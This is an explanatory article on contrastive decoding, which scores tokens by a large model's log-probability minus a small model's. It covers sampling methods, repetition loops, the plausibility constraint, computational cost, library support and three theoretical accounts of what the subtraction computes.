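# Contrastive decoding between small and large language models: how it changes text and what it shows about scale

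## How language models generate text, and why the most probable text is poor

Contrastive decoding generates text with two language models at once. It scores each candidate for the next word by how much more probability a large model gives it than a small model does, and favours candidates with high scores. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Contrastive Decoding* because the text to which a language model assigns the highest probability is usually bad.

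### From scores to probabilities

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. "Unicorn", for instance, is two tokens in the models that Li and colleagues used, "unic" and "orn". Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

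p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Every probability comes out above zero, and together they add up to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, the text so far is "The unicorns lived in a remote", and the model gives the tokens logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into the following probabilities:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
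|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| valley | 3 | 0.644 | −0.44 | 0.865 | 0.455 |
| village | 2 | 0.237 | −1.44 | 0.117 | 0.276 |
| forest | 1 | 0.087 | −2.44 | 0.016 | 0.167 |
| cave | 0 | 0.032 | −3.44 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

The temperature in the last two columns is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which concentrates probability on the most likely token. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and spreads probability more evenly, and as the temperature grows, all tokens approach equal probability.

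The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is always zero or negative, and it is closer to zero for more likely tokens. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. A product of several hundred small numbers is unwieldy, and logarithms turn it into a sum. If "valley" has probability 0.644 and the token after it has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.322, and its log-probability is −0.44 − 0.69 = −1.13.

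Subtracting two logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio, log a − log b = log(a/b). If one model gives a token probability 0.2 and another gives it 0.05, the difference between the two log-probabilities is log 4, or about 1.39. This difference measures how many times more likely the token is under one model than under the other, whether the token is common or rare. It is zero when both models give the token the same probability.

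Perplexity summarizes the log-probabilities of a passage as one number that measures how badly a model predicts it. It equals e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. For the two-token passage above, the average is −0.57 and the perplexity is about 1.8. A perplexity of 12 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had given equal probability to 12 tokens at every step. Lower perplexity is better when the text is someone else's writing, but not necessarily when it is the model's own output, as the measurements below show.

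### Choosing a token

A language model produces only a probability distribution over the next token. A separate rule, called the decoding method, uses this distribution to choose a token, which is then added to the context for the next prediction. Repeating these steps generates text one token at a time.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, here "valley", but this can miss the most probable passage. Suppose the most probable token after "valley" has probability 0.3, while the most probable one after "village" has 0.9. The pair starting with "valley" then has probability 0.193 and the pair starting with "village" has 0.213, so greedy decoding misses the more probable pair. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts, perhaps 5 or 16. At each step it extends each of them with every possible token, adds up the log-probabilities, and keeps only the highest-scoring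 few. It is still an approximation, because no practical search can check every possible passage.

Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "cave" turns up about once in thirty tries. Before drawing, most systems that use sampling cut off the unlikely end of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 in the example, "valley" rises to 0.73 and "village" to 0.27, and the other two drop out. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold p. With p = 0.9 it keeps three tokens here, since the first two reach only 0.881. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed the nucleus rule because a fixed k suits some contexts and not others. The nucleus rule keeps fewer tokens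 after "unic", which has one sensible next token, than after "she bought a", which has hundreds.

### Searching for the likeliest text

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether the text a model scores highest is also the best text. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). With each decoding method, they generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from the opening words of real web pages, then compared them with the human-written continuations. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

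| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling, no truncation | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Nearly three quarters of the passages generated by greedy decoding ended in a loop. Measuring repetition makes beam search look better than it is, because wider beams produced shorter texts with less room to repeat. GPT-2 Large with 32 beams continued a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more beams, it produced no text at all.

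The model gives the loop a higher probability than ordinary prose, so a weak search is not to blame. Li and colleagues later measured this with Wikipedia text. The average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive text, −2.93 for sampled text and −3.20 for human text. The repetitive text therefore had a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 25 for the human text. Any method that looks for the highest score will favor the repetition, and a better search will do so more reliably.

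Part of the explanation is that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Holtzman and colleagues found this for nearly every phrase they tried, including phrases drawn at random. Once a greedy decoder has repeated a sentence two or three times, repeating it again is the most probable continuation.

There is also a statistical reason, which would apply even to a perfect model. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, illustrate it with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 0.08%, whereas the probability of getting 13, 14 or 15 heads is over 53%. Any particular sequence with 14 heads is about 160 times less likely than all heads, but there are 38,760 such sequences. The most likely sequence is therefore atypical, because ordinary sequences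 mix likely and less likely results. Prose is similar in that most words are fairly predictable but an occasional one is not. Ahmed and Singh summarise earlier studies as finding that the quality of generated text rises with its probability up to a point and then falls.

Holtzman and colleagues also conjectured that writers avoid stating the obvious, so nobody would bother to write a text in which every word is as predictable as possible. They inferred that training larger models on the same next-word objective was unlikely to solve the problem.

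### Repetition since GPT-2

That forecast has held up in part. Li and colleagues reported the 4-gram repeat rate of greedy decoding, which is the share of four-token runs that duplicate another run in the same text. The rate was 71% for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 40% for GPT-3 Davinci, OpenAI's much larger model from 2020. Scale reduced repetition considerably, but the text was still unpleasant to read. Newer studies count repetition differently, so the figures that follow are not directly comparable with these.

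In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping only if some run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, three sizes of the same model (DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen) looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. QwQ-32B, a different model as large as the biggest of these, looped in only 4%, but a small model trained to imitate it looped in 30%. Some ordinary instruction-tuned models hardly looped at all. So size matters, but training can matter as much, and Pipis and colleagues point to imperfect learning as a key cause.

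Larger models also fall into loops. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) measured how often a newly generated token extended a run of four or more tokens that had already appeared. With no countermeasure, this happened at 12.4% of steps on average across three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some of the prompts called for repetition, so not all of that 12.4% was error. The rates were lower in models of 70 and 120 billion parameters, but loops persisted. Those models had been compressed to 4-bit numbers, which tends to make repetition worse.

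### Sampling and its costs

Sampling avoids most loops but makes the text less coherent. GPT-2 Large, sampled without truncation from the unicorn prompt, produced cattle that speak a "beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable, together receive too much probability. If the tail had a 2% chance of supplying each token, a passage of 100 tokens would contain at least one tail token 87% of the time, and the model would have to continue from that mistake.

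Truncation removes the worst of this. Nucleus sampling came closest to human perplexity in the table above and led on a combined measure of human judgement and diversity, but it does not keep a text on its subject. Li and colleagues show GPT-2 XL continuing an encyclopedia entry on a Sonic the Hedgehog game with nucleus sampling. The continuation soon turns into an email header and then a first-person address to a singer. Each step is plausible enough given the one before, but no step refers back to the entry as a whole. Greater size helped little in 2022. Sampled text from GPT-2 XL scored 0.56 for similarity in meaning to the prompt, and sampled text from GPT-3 Davinci scored 0.57.

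Truncation also excludes some tokens that people would choose. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, compared human and machine choices at about 100,000 points in Wikipedia text, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The standard methods overwhelmingly took the token that the model ranked first or second. People chose tokens ranked third to twelfth, or lower, much more often than these methods did. Ding and colleagues also cite a finding that 8% to 18% of the tokens people choose lie outside the usual cut-offs, so a truncated sampler could never produce them. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a better model would not necessarily fix this, because a top-k rule must exclude some acceptable continuations wherever there are more than k of them.

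Truncation can even bring the loops back. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one that can be drawn. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, fed repeated sentences and snippets to eleven open models. At this setting, 71% to 100% of the repeated units, depending on the model, reached a state with no possible exit and were still in it when the test ended. Without truncation, none did. In free generation with the developers' recommended settings, loops were less common and depended on the kind of text. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose but in 21% of its structured output, such as tables, lists and data files. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%.

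In practice, the choice of decoding method depends on the task. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational and creative systems largely no longer use beam search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists nucleus sampling as the default for open-ended tasks and greedy decoding as suited to code and factual questions, where there is often one right answer. Translation has long used beam search for a similar reason, since the source sentence limits what the output can say.

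### Model families

All these methods use the distribution of a single model. However, developers usually release models in families of several sizes, with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same or similar training data. GPT-2 ranges from roughly 100 million parameters to 1.5 billion (GPT-2 XL), and Meta's OPT family includes models with 125 million and 13 billion. Because the models in a family share a vocabulary, they assign probabilities to the same list of tokens at every point in a text, so their log-probabilities are comparable token by token.

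Larger models in a family predict text better on average (their perplexity on human writing is lower), but the size of this advantage varies widely from token to token. After "unic", a small model and a large one both give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the larger model has almost no advantage. In a passage that has begun to repeat itself, both may rank the repetition first, but Li and colleagues observed that the larger model often gives it less probability and leaves more for other continuations. Elsewhere, the larger model may have learned a fact that the smaller one lacks. Subtracting one set of log-probabilities from the other cancels whatever the two models share. The remainder may contain only the knowledge and coherence that come with scale, or it may also contain noise and the small model's peculiar errors.

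## The method step by step: subtracting a small model from a large one

### A forerunner in dialogue systems

The chatbots of the mid-2010s tended to reply "I don't know", or something equally safe, whatever the other person had written. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, blamed the rule for choosing a reply. (Their first author is Jiwei Li. Xiang Lisa Li led the 2022 paper on contrastive decoding.) The usual rule took the reply T with the highest probability given the message S, and "I don't know" is a passable answer to nearly any message. They proposed subtracting the log-probability that the same reply has with no message in front of it:

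score(T) = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

λ sets the weight of the second term. At λ = 1, the score is the logarithm of p(T | S) / p(T), or the pointwise mutual information of the message and the reply. The ratio measures how many times more probable the reply is given the message.

Suppose the message asks what someone had for lunch. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.02 and "Lentil soup" a probability of 0.001. Without the message, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.000001. The usual rule picks "I don't know". The message doubled the probability of that reply but multiplied the probability of "Lentil soup" by a thousand, so the new score ranks "Lentil soup" first.

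Penalizing p(T) sometimes rewarded ungrammatical sentences, because a reply can have a high p(T) for being grammatical as well as for being dull. The remedy in the 2015 paper was to apply the penalty only to the first few words of a reply and to choose the later words by ordinary probability. Contrastive decoding can also reward ungrammatical text, but it uses a different remedy.

### Replacing the missing message with a smaller model

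In 2022, Li and colleagues subtracted the scores of a smaller model instead of those of the same model without the message. They call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. They reasoned that the faults of large models, such as repetition, drifting off the subject and self-contradiction, are more common in small ones. Text that is highly probable because of such a fault should therefore score well under the amateur too, so the subtraction removes much of its score. A fact that only the expert has learned keeps its score, because the amateur gives it little probability.

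Their opening example concerns Barack Obama's birth in Honolulu, Hawaii. The expert gives a good deal of probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which would repeat what the text has already said, and a sampler might draw "Washington". The correct continuation, "1961", has an expert probability of only 0.1, but it has a much better contrast than the repetitive tokens. (The contrast is the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's.)

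Li and colleagues checked the premise on the Wikipedia text for which plain probability had ranked repetition first. The contrast averaged 0.21 per token for repetitive text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.62 for human text. All three averages are above zero, so the expert predicted even the repetitive text better than the amateur did, by a factor of about 1.2 per token, compared with about 1.9 for human text. Repetitive text scores lowest because the expert's advantage is smallest there. The averages for sampled and human text are very close. On this evidence, the contrast is good at separating repetitive text from ordinary prose, but much less so at separating prose that stays on its subject from prose that wanders.

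### The algorithm

Generating one token takes four steps:

1. Run both models on the text so far, which gives two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Find the expert's most probable token, and drop every token whose expert probability is less than α times as high. Li and colleagues call this rule the plausibility constraint and set α to 0.1 throughout.
3. Score each remaining token by its contrast.
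4. Add the score to the running total of the partial text that the token extends, and keep the five partial texts with the highest totals.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to one formula:

score(x) = log p_exp(x) − log p_ama(x), if p_exp(x) ≥ α · max p_exp
score(x) = −∞, otherwise

Here max p_exp is the probability of the expert's top token. The running total in step 4 is the logarithm of another ratio, the probability of the whole passage under the expert divided by its probability under the amateur. Li and colleagues use beam search with five beams to look for the passage that maximizes this ratio, considering only tokens that pass the constraint.

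The formula uses the expert's probability only to determine which tokens are admissible and to form the numerator of the ratio. A token with an expert probability of 0.06 can score higher than one with 0.5 if the amateur's probability for it is low enough.

### Weakening the amateur

The method needs no training, so the main design choice is which model to use as the amateur. Li and colleagues used the smallest model in each family, pairing OPT-125M with OPT-13B and GPT-2 small (about 100 million parameters) with GPT-2 XL. They also adjusted the amateur in two ways.

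One adjustment is the amateur temperature τ, which divides the amateur's logits but not the expert's. When τ is very high, the subtraction takes about the same amount from every token, so the method becomes a search for the expert's most probable text, which is repetitive. When τ is low, the subtraction penalizes the amateur's highest-ranked tokens more heavily. Li and colleagues used a τ of 1.0 for OPT and 0.5 for GPT-2.

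Li and colleagues also give the amateur less context. The expert receives the whole prompt, while the amateur receives only the prompt's last token and the text generated since. Without the rest of the prompt, the amateur lacks the information to stay on topic, so the contrast favors tokens that depend on the prompt. They point out that if the same model serves as both expert and amateur, and the amateur lacks the context, contrastive decoding becomes the mutual-information objective used in the earlier dialogue method.

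The full system therefore combines two contrasts, one between a large and a small model and one between a model with the prompt and a model without it. Either could improve the text, so an improvement is not necessarily due to the difference in scale.

The amateur can be a model that only counts the phrases in the text so far, rather than a neural network, as Li and colleagues describe. Subtracting its scores penalizes repeated phrases, and with τ close to zero the penalty approaches an older rule that forbids them.

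### Why the score needs a constraint

Without step 2, two opposite failures would ruin the method. The first comes from tokens that are extremely unlikely under both models. In the Hawaii example, the token "Net-Message" has an expert probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, so a sampler would draw it about once in 300 million tries. Its amateur probability is even lower, at 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The expert gives it roughly 40,000 times as much probability as the amateur does, and its contrast of 10.6 is the highest of any token. Ratios this extreme are probably close to meaningless. Training does little to make either model's probability for such a token accurate to within a factor of a thousand, and with tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, there are many chances for an extreme ratio to occur by accident.

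The constraint removes "Net-Message". Since "1961" has a probability of 0.1, the expert's top token has a probability of at least 0.1, and the cutoff is at least 0.01. The probability of "Net-Message" is more than three million times smaller than the cutoff.

The opposite failure affects tokens that are clearly right. "Orn" after "unic" has a probability of about 0.99 under both models, so its contrast is only 0.0006. Almost any token that is slightly more probable under the expert than under the amateur would score higher, and the word would come out misspelled. Much of what small models have learned is correct, including basic grammar, and subtraction alone would penalize all of it. With the constraint, the cutoff after "unic" is 0.099, and all the other tokens together have a probability of only 0.01. "Orn" is the only candidate left, so it is chosen regardless of its contrast.

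With α = 0.1, a token whose expert probability is 0.1 or more always passes. Once the top token's probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91, no other token can pass, so the amateur has no influence on that step.

The constraint protects "orn", but it probably also protects some repetition. Li and colleagues argue that the expert is highly confident about easy decisions but less so about the amateur's bad habits, where it leaves some probability for better continuations. That is plausible at the start of a loop, but Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase grows more probable each time it recurs. If the expert's probability for the next token of a repeated phrase rises above 0.91, the constraint leaves that token as the only choice, just as nucleus sampling does in the locked loops that Chen and Wang studied. The subtraction therefore has to steer the text away from a loop early, while the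 constraint still allows other tokens.

Researchers still treat some kind of plausibility constraint as necessary. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on reducing factual errors without retraining. Many of the decoding methods it covers subtract one weighted log-probability from another. Huang warns that without a plausibility constraint, a tiny probability in the subtracted model can promote a word that is implausible under the preferred model.

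### A version with adjustable strength

The original method ranks the admissible tokens by the contrast alone. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced a milder version, which adds a fraction of the contrast to the expert's own score. It works directly on logits:

s_CD = (1 + β) · s_exp − β · s_ama

Here s_exp and s_ama are the logits that the large model (the expert) and the small model (the amateur) give a token, and β is the contrast strength. The formula can also be written as s_exp + β(s_exp − s_ama). It has the same form as the formula in DExperts, a 2021 method for steering one model with two others.

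A little algebra shows what it does to the probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of s_CD, and

exp(s_CD) = exp(s_exp) × [exp(s_exp) / exp(s_ama)]^β

The sum in each model's softmax is the same for every token at a given step, so replacing the exponentials with probabilities multiplies every token's value by the same constant. The constant disappears when the softmax rescales the values to add up to 1. This leaves

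p_CD ∝ p_exp × (p_exp / p_ama)^β

where ∝ means "proportional to". The new probability is the expert's own probability, adjusted by the ratio between the two models. At β = 0 the adjustment vanishes and only the expert is left. As β grows, the ratio outweighs the expert's probability, until the token with the highest ratio takes nearly everything. That is the token with the highest contrast, so a very large β gives back the original method (with τ = 1).

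The constraint is also simpler in logits. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and log 0.1 is −2.30, so with α = 0.1 a token passes if its logit is no more than 2.30 below the highest one.

The factor 1 + β keeps the weights on the two models adding up to 1, so if both models gave identical logits, the formula would return them unchanged. Raising β therefore does not inflate the scores in general, and a temperature applied afterwards for sampling keeps its usual effect. O'Brien and Lewis mostly used greedy decoding instead of beam search, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. Their experts were LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023.

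Their formula has since become the standard notation for a family of methods. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, define contrastive decoding by the same expression, except that they write α for the contrast strength. In some of the methods they survey, the subtracted scores come from an earlier layer of the same network rather than from a smaller model, and in others they come from the same model given a distorted image.

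### A worked example

The table below gives invented probabilities for four tokens. All other tokens together have a probability of 0.049 under the expert, so none of them can reach the cutoff of 0.05. The last three columns give the final probabilities after the constraint, for three values of β.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Contrast | Passes at α = 0.1 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
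| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.34 | yes | 0.526 | 0.375 | 0.229 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.41 | yes | 0.316 | 0.326 | 0.289 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.03 | 5 | 1.61 | yes | 0.158 | 0.298 | 0.482 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.61 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding with the expert alone picks A. Subtraction without a constraint picks D because it has the highest ratio of the four, even though the expert assigns D a probability of only 0.001. The original method excludes D because that probability is below the 0.05 cutoff, then picks C, which has the highest contrast of the remaining three.

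Setting β = 0.5 multiplies each expert probability by the square root of the ratio. For A this gives 0.50 × 0.845 = 0.423, and for C it gives 0.15 × 2.236 = 0.335. A stays in first place, but its lead over C shrinks from a factor of 3.3 to about 1.3. C's ratio is 7 times A's, so C overtakes A when 7^β reaches 3.33, at a β of about 0.62. B never leads, because C passes it at a β of about 0.58, while A is still ahead of both.

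D would do no harm at β = 0.5 even without the constraint. Its value would be 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, far below the others, and it would rank first only if β passed about 1.7. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that their results depended little on α as long as β stayed below 1. The original method needs the constraint, but in the milder method it is closer to a safety measure.

The table doesn't show whether C is a better choice than A, because the same eight probabilities can occur whether the subtraction improves the text or makes it worse. It improves the text if A repeats an earlier phrase and C is a fact that the amateur never learned, but makes it worse if A is the right word and easy to predict.

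### How strong the subtraction is

Results from the two papers are hard to compare because one varies τ and the other varies β. Both parameters set the weight of the amateur's logits relative to the expert's. That weight is 1/τ in the original method, which divides the amateur's logits by τ, and β/(1 + β) in the later version.

| Setting | Weight of the amateur's logits relative to the expert's |
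|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.5 (usual setting for LLaMA) | 0.33 |
| β = 1 | 0.50 |
| τ = 1 (OPT) | 1 |
| τ = 0.5 (GPT-2) | 2 |

The subtraction in the GPT-2 experiments was thus six times as heavy as in most of the LLaMA experiments. No positive β can reproduce it, because β/(1 + β) is always below 1. The original method with τ = 3, however, would rank the tokens at any one step exactly as β = 0.5 does. O'Brien and Lewis excluded equal weights because a lighter subtraction did better in their trials. Their experiments on reasoning and the earlier ones on stories and news therefore tested rather different versions of contrastive decoding.

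### Requirements and cost

The two models must share a vocabulary. If one model treats "unicorn" as a single token and the other splits it in two, the method has no matching pair of numbers to subtract. Some models from different families meet this condition. Li and colleagues also ran the method with GPT-J as the expert and GPT-2 small as the amateur. Different organizations trained these two models on different data, but they share a tokenizer.

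The program also needs both models' scores for every token that might pass the constraint. An online service that returns only finished text does not provide these scores, so the method suits models that users can run themselves.

A suitable amateur may be harder to find. O'Brien and Lewis used a LLaMA-style model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same data as the larger LLaMA models. Meta never released the smaller model's weights, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results that depend on it.

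Contrastive decoding adds little computation. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur adds 1.5/65.2, or 2.3%, to the work of a 65-billion-parameter expert. The answers in O'Brien and Lewis's test were also about 1% longer, which brings the total to 3.25%. By the same rule, OPT-125M adds about 1% to OPT-13B, and GPT-2 small adds about 7% to GPT-2 XL. O'Brien and Lewis compare this with self-consistency, which generates many solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer. Each extra solution requires another full run of the large model.

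These percentages count only arithmetic. The computer must also hold both models in memory and run the small one at every step. The 3.25% figure also assumes that the program keeps only one partial text at a time. With five beams, both models process five partial texts at each step, so the original method needs roughly five times the arithmetic of greedy decoding, and nearly all of the increase comes from the beams. The method was still practical in 2022, when Li and colleagues generated 256 tokens in 8 seconds on a single graphics card.

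The amateur model can offset some of the time it adds. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. Wang and colleagues describe a method that combines this with contrastive decoding, using the same small model for both the drafts and the scores to subtract.

### Support in open-source software

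O'Brien and Lewis fit the calculation into three lines of code, and Li and colleagues published their own program. But users of the main libraries still have to implement the method themselves.

Transformers, a widely used library from the company Hugging Face, is one example. Its 2026 guide to version 5.4, *Generation strategies*, presents greedy search, sampling and beam search as the basic methods. Users can load code for other methods from a shared repository, and the guide does not list contrastive decoding between two models. An older edition, *Text generation strategies*, describes a hook that lets users add custom code to change the scores before the program chooses a token. It also mentions a filter named min-p, which is the plausibility constraint without the subtraction.

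Two other features in the older guide are easy to confuse with contrastive decoding. "Contrastive search" uses a single model and penalizes candidates that resemble the text so far. It is now a separate community repository on Hugging Face. "Assisted decoding" loads a second, smaller model for speculative decoding, which doesn't subtract the small model's scores.

vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has a similar hook. vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, written for version 0.33 in 2026, shows how to insert code that alters the scores before sampling. A user could do the subtraction there, but would have to arrange for the amateur to run alongside the expert.

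An attempt to add the method to llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, failed. A user named logikstate (2023) opened a request under the title of O'Brien and Lewis's paper. One developer replied that the method looked complicated because an ordinary sampler needs only one model's scores. Another wrote example code but did not finish it. They also lacked a suitable amateur, because Meta had not released the 1.5-billion-parameter model and OpenLLaMA 3B, an independent imitation of LLaMA, had a different vocabulary. One contributor tried TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with different training data, and got worse results than without contrastive decoding. This was a single informal trial without published figures, so it is weak evidence about the method. An automatic rule closed the request as inactive in April 2024.

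## Theories of what the subtraction computes

Whether C is a better choice than A in the worked example depends on what the ratio of the two models' probabilities measures. Li and colleagues (2022) offered two interpretations, that the ratio finds the text most recognisable as the expert's and that it finds text that would inform a less knowledgeable listener. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the subtraction estimates the output of a much larger model that nobody has trained. All three accounts lead to the same formula, but they imply that it fails in different situations.

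### Text recognisable as the expert's

Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two models writes a passage, and a judge who knows both models' probabilities has to guess the writer. In an appendix, Li and colleagues measure how strongly a passage x points to the expert. They use pointwise mutual information, the quantity that the 2015 dialogue method used for a message and a reply:

PMI(x, expert) = log [p_exp(x) / p(x)]

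Here p(x) is the probability of the passage before anyone knows who wrote it. Because the coin is fair, p(x) = 0.5 · p_exp(x) + 0.5 · p_ama(x). Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by p_exp(x) gives

PMI(x, expert) = −log [0.5 + 0.5 · p_ama(x) / p_exp(x)]

The right-hand side depends only on the ratio p_exp/p_ama and rises with it, so the passage with the highest contrast is also the strongest evidence for the expert. Bayes' rule shows this more simply. The judge's odds that the expert wrote the passage are p_exp/p_ama, and the contrast is the logarithm of those odds. For token C, which has a ratio of 5, the odds are 5 to 1 in favor of the expert.

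The derivation is correct, but it restates the objective and doesn't explain why the resulting text reads well. Li and colleagues scored three continuations of a Wikipedia biography of an air force officer named Headlam. The total contrast was 185.9 for the human continuation, 158.9 for a nucleus sample, and 56.7 for a loop about medals from the Battle of the Bulge. Even for the loop, the odds in favour of the expert are about 4 × 10²⁴ to 1. The mutual information is at most log 2, or 0.69, and all three passages match that maximum to more than 20 decimal places. By this measure the loop is practically as recognisable as the human continuation, so being recognisable can't be what makes text good.

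The ranking also places the human passage above one that a model generated. So a high contrast seems to reflect whatever changes as models grow, more than the expert's authorship, and human writing has more of that quality than the expert's own samples. Even then, the account depends on a further premise, that the habits separating the expert from the amateur are good ones. But "Net-Message", which is nonsense, also points strongly to the expert.

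### A speaker and a less informed listener

The other account in the 2022 paper comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language to communicate. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperation between speaker and listener. Later linguists, including Laurence Horn and Stephen Levinson, described a trade-off in which a speaker should be truthful, fluent and relevant, but also informative. Li and colleagues treat the expert as a knowledgeable speaker and the amateur as a listener who knows less. The expert's probability and the plausibility constraint keep the text fluent and relevant, while subtracting the amateur's log-probability penalizes words the listener could have guessed.

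The subtraction can be read through information theory, where an event of probability p carries −log p of information. The contrast is then the expert's log-probability plus the information the token carries for the amateur. After a sentence that mentions Honolulu, another "Honolulu" carries almost no information for the amateur.

This account is weak because a word can be hard to guess without being informative. Suppose the expert gives 1961 and 1962 equal probability as Obama's birth year, and the amateur gives both the same low probability. The subtraction then gives the wrong year the same score as the right one. A proper model of a listener would have to check whether the text conveyed its message. *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation* (2019) describes a listener that tries to reconstruct the input from the text. For summarization, this listener is trained to produce a sentence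 of the source document from a sentence of the summary. The speaker then favours summaries from which the listener can recover the original. The amateur in contrastive decoding only measures how unexpected each word is and doesn't try to recover the input.

The amateur is also an odd stand-in for a human reader, who knows far more than OPT-125M and has read the whole prompt, whereas Li and colleagues gave their amateur only the prompt's last token. If the amateur represented the reader, a better-informed amateur should improve the text, but smaller amateurs generally work better. The communication account works best as a motivation for the objective, since it gives little guidance on which amateur to use or how heavily to subtract.

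### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang and colleagues reason that because the models in a family differ mainly in size, a token whose logit is lower in the large model than in the small one would presumably have an even lower logit in a model larger than both. On this view, subtracting the small model's logits extrapolates the trend toward that larger model.

To make this exact, let N_exp and N_ama be the numbers of parameters in the two models. The theorem assumes that each token's logit is a straight-line function of the logarithm of model size:

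s(N) = a + b · log N

The numbers a and b vary by token and context. A token with a positive b becomes more likely as models grow.

With an amateur temperature of τ, the original method ranks tokens by

s_CD = s_exp − s_ama / τ

The first step is to split s_exp into (1 − 1/τ) · s_exp and (1/τ) · s_exp, and to group the second part with the amateur's term:

s_CD = (1 − 1/τ) · s_exp + (1/τ) · (s_exp − s_ama)

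Next, take out the factor (1 − 1/τ). Dividing 1/τ by 1 − 1/τ gives 1/(τ − 1), so

s_CD = (1 − 1/τ) · [s_exp + (s_exp − s_ama) / (τ − 1)]

The square brackets now contain the adjustable formula of O'Brien and Lewis, with β = 1/(τ − 1).

The straight-line assumption comes in only at this point. It makes s_exp − s_ama equal to b · (log N_exp − log N_ama), and the brackets become

a + b · [log N_exp + β · (log N_exp − log N_ama)]

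This is the logit that the line gives for a model whose log size is the quantity in the inner brackets. Undoing the logarithm gives the size of that hypothetical model:

N_hyp = N_exp × (N_exp / N_ama)^β

The result contains neither a nor b, so it is the same for every token, and the whole distribution belongs to one hypothetical model. The remaining factor, 1 − 1/τ, is below 1 and multiplies every logit, which is equivalent to a temperature of τ/(τ − 1), or 1 + β. The original formula therefore gives the hypothetical larger model's distribution, somewhat flattened by the higher temperature. O'Brien and Lewis's version omits the factor and gives the same model's distribution at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding picks the same token with either version.

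Chang and colleagues do not report sizes for particular pairs of models. The figures below come from putting parameter counts into the formula.

| Expert | Amateur | β | Equivalent τ | Size of the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25 | 5 | about 170 billion |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.5 | 3 | about 430 billion |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 | 2 | about 2.8 trillion |
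| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 70 million | 0.11 | 10 | about 11.5 billion |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 70 million | 1 | 2 | about 680 billion |
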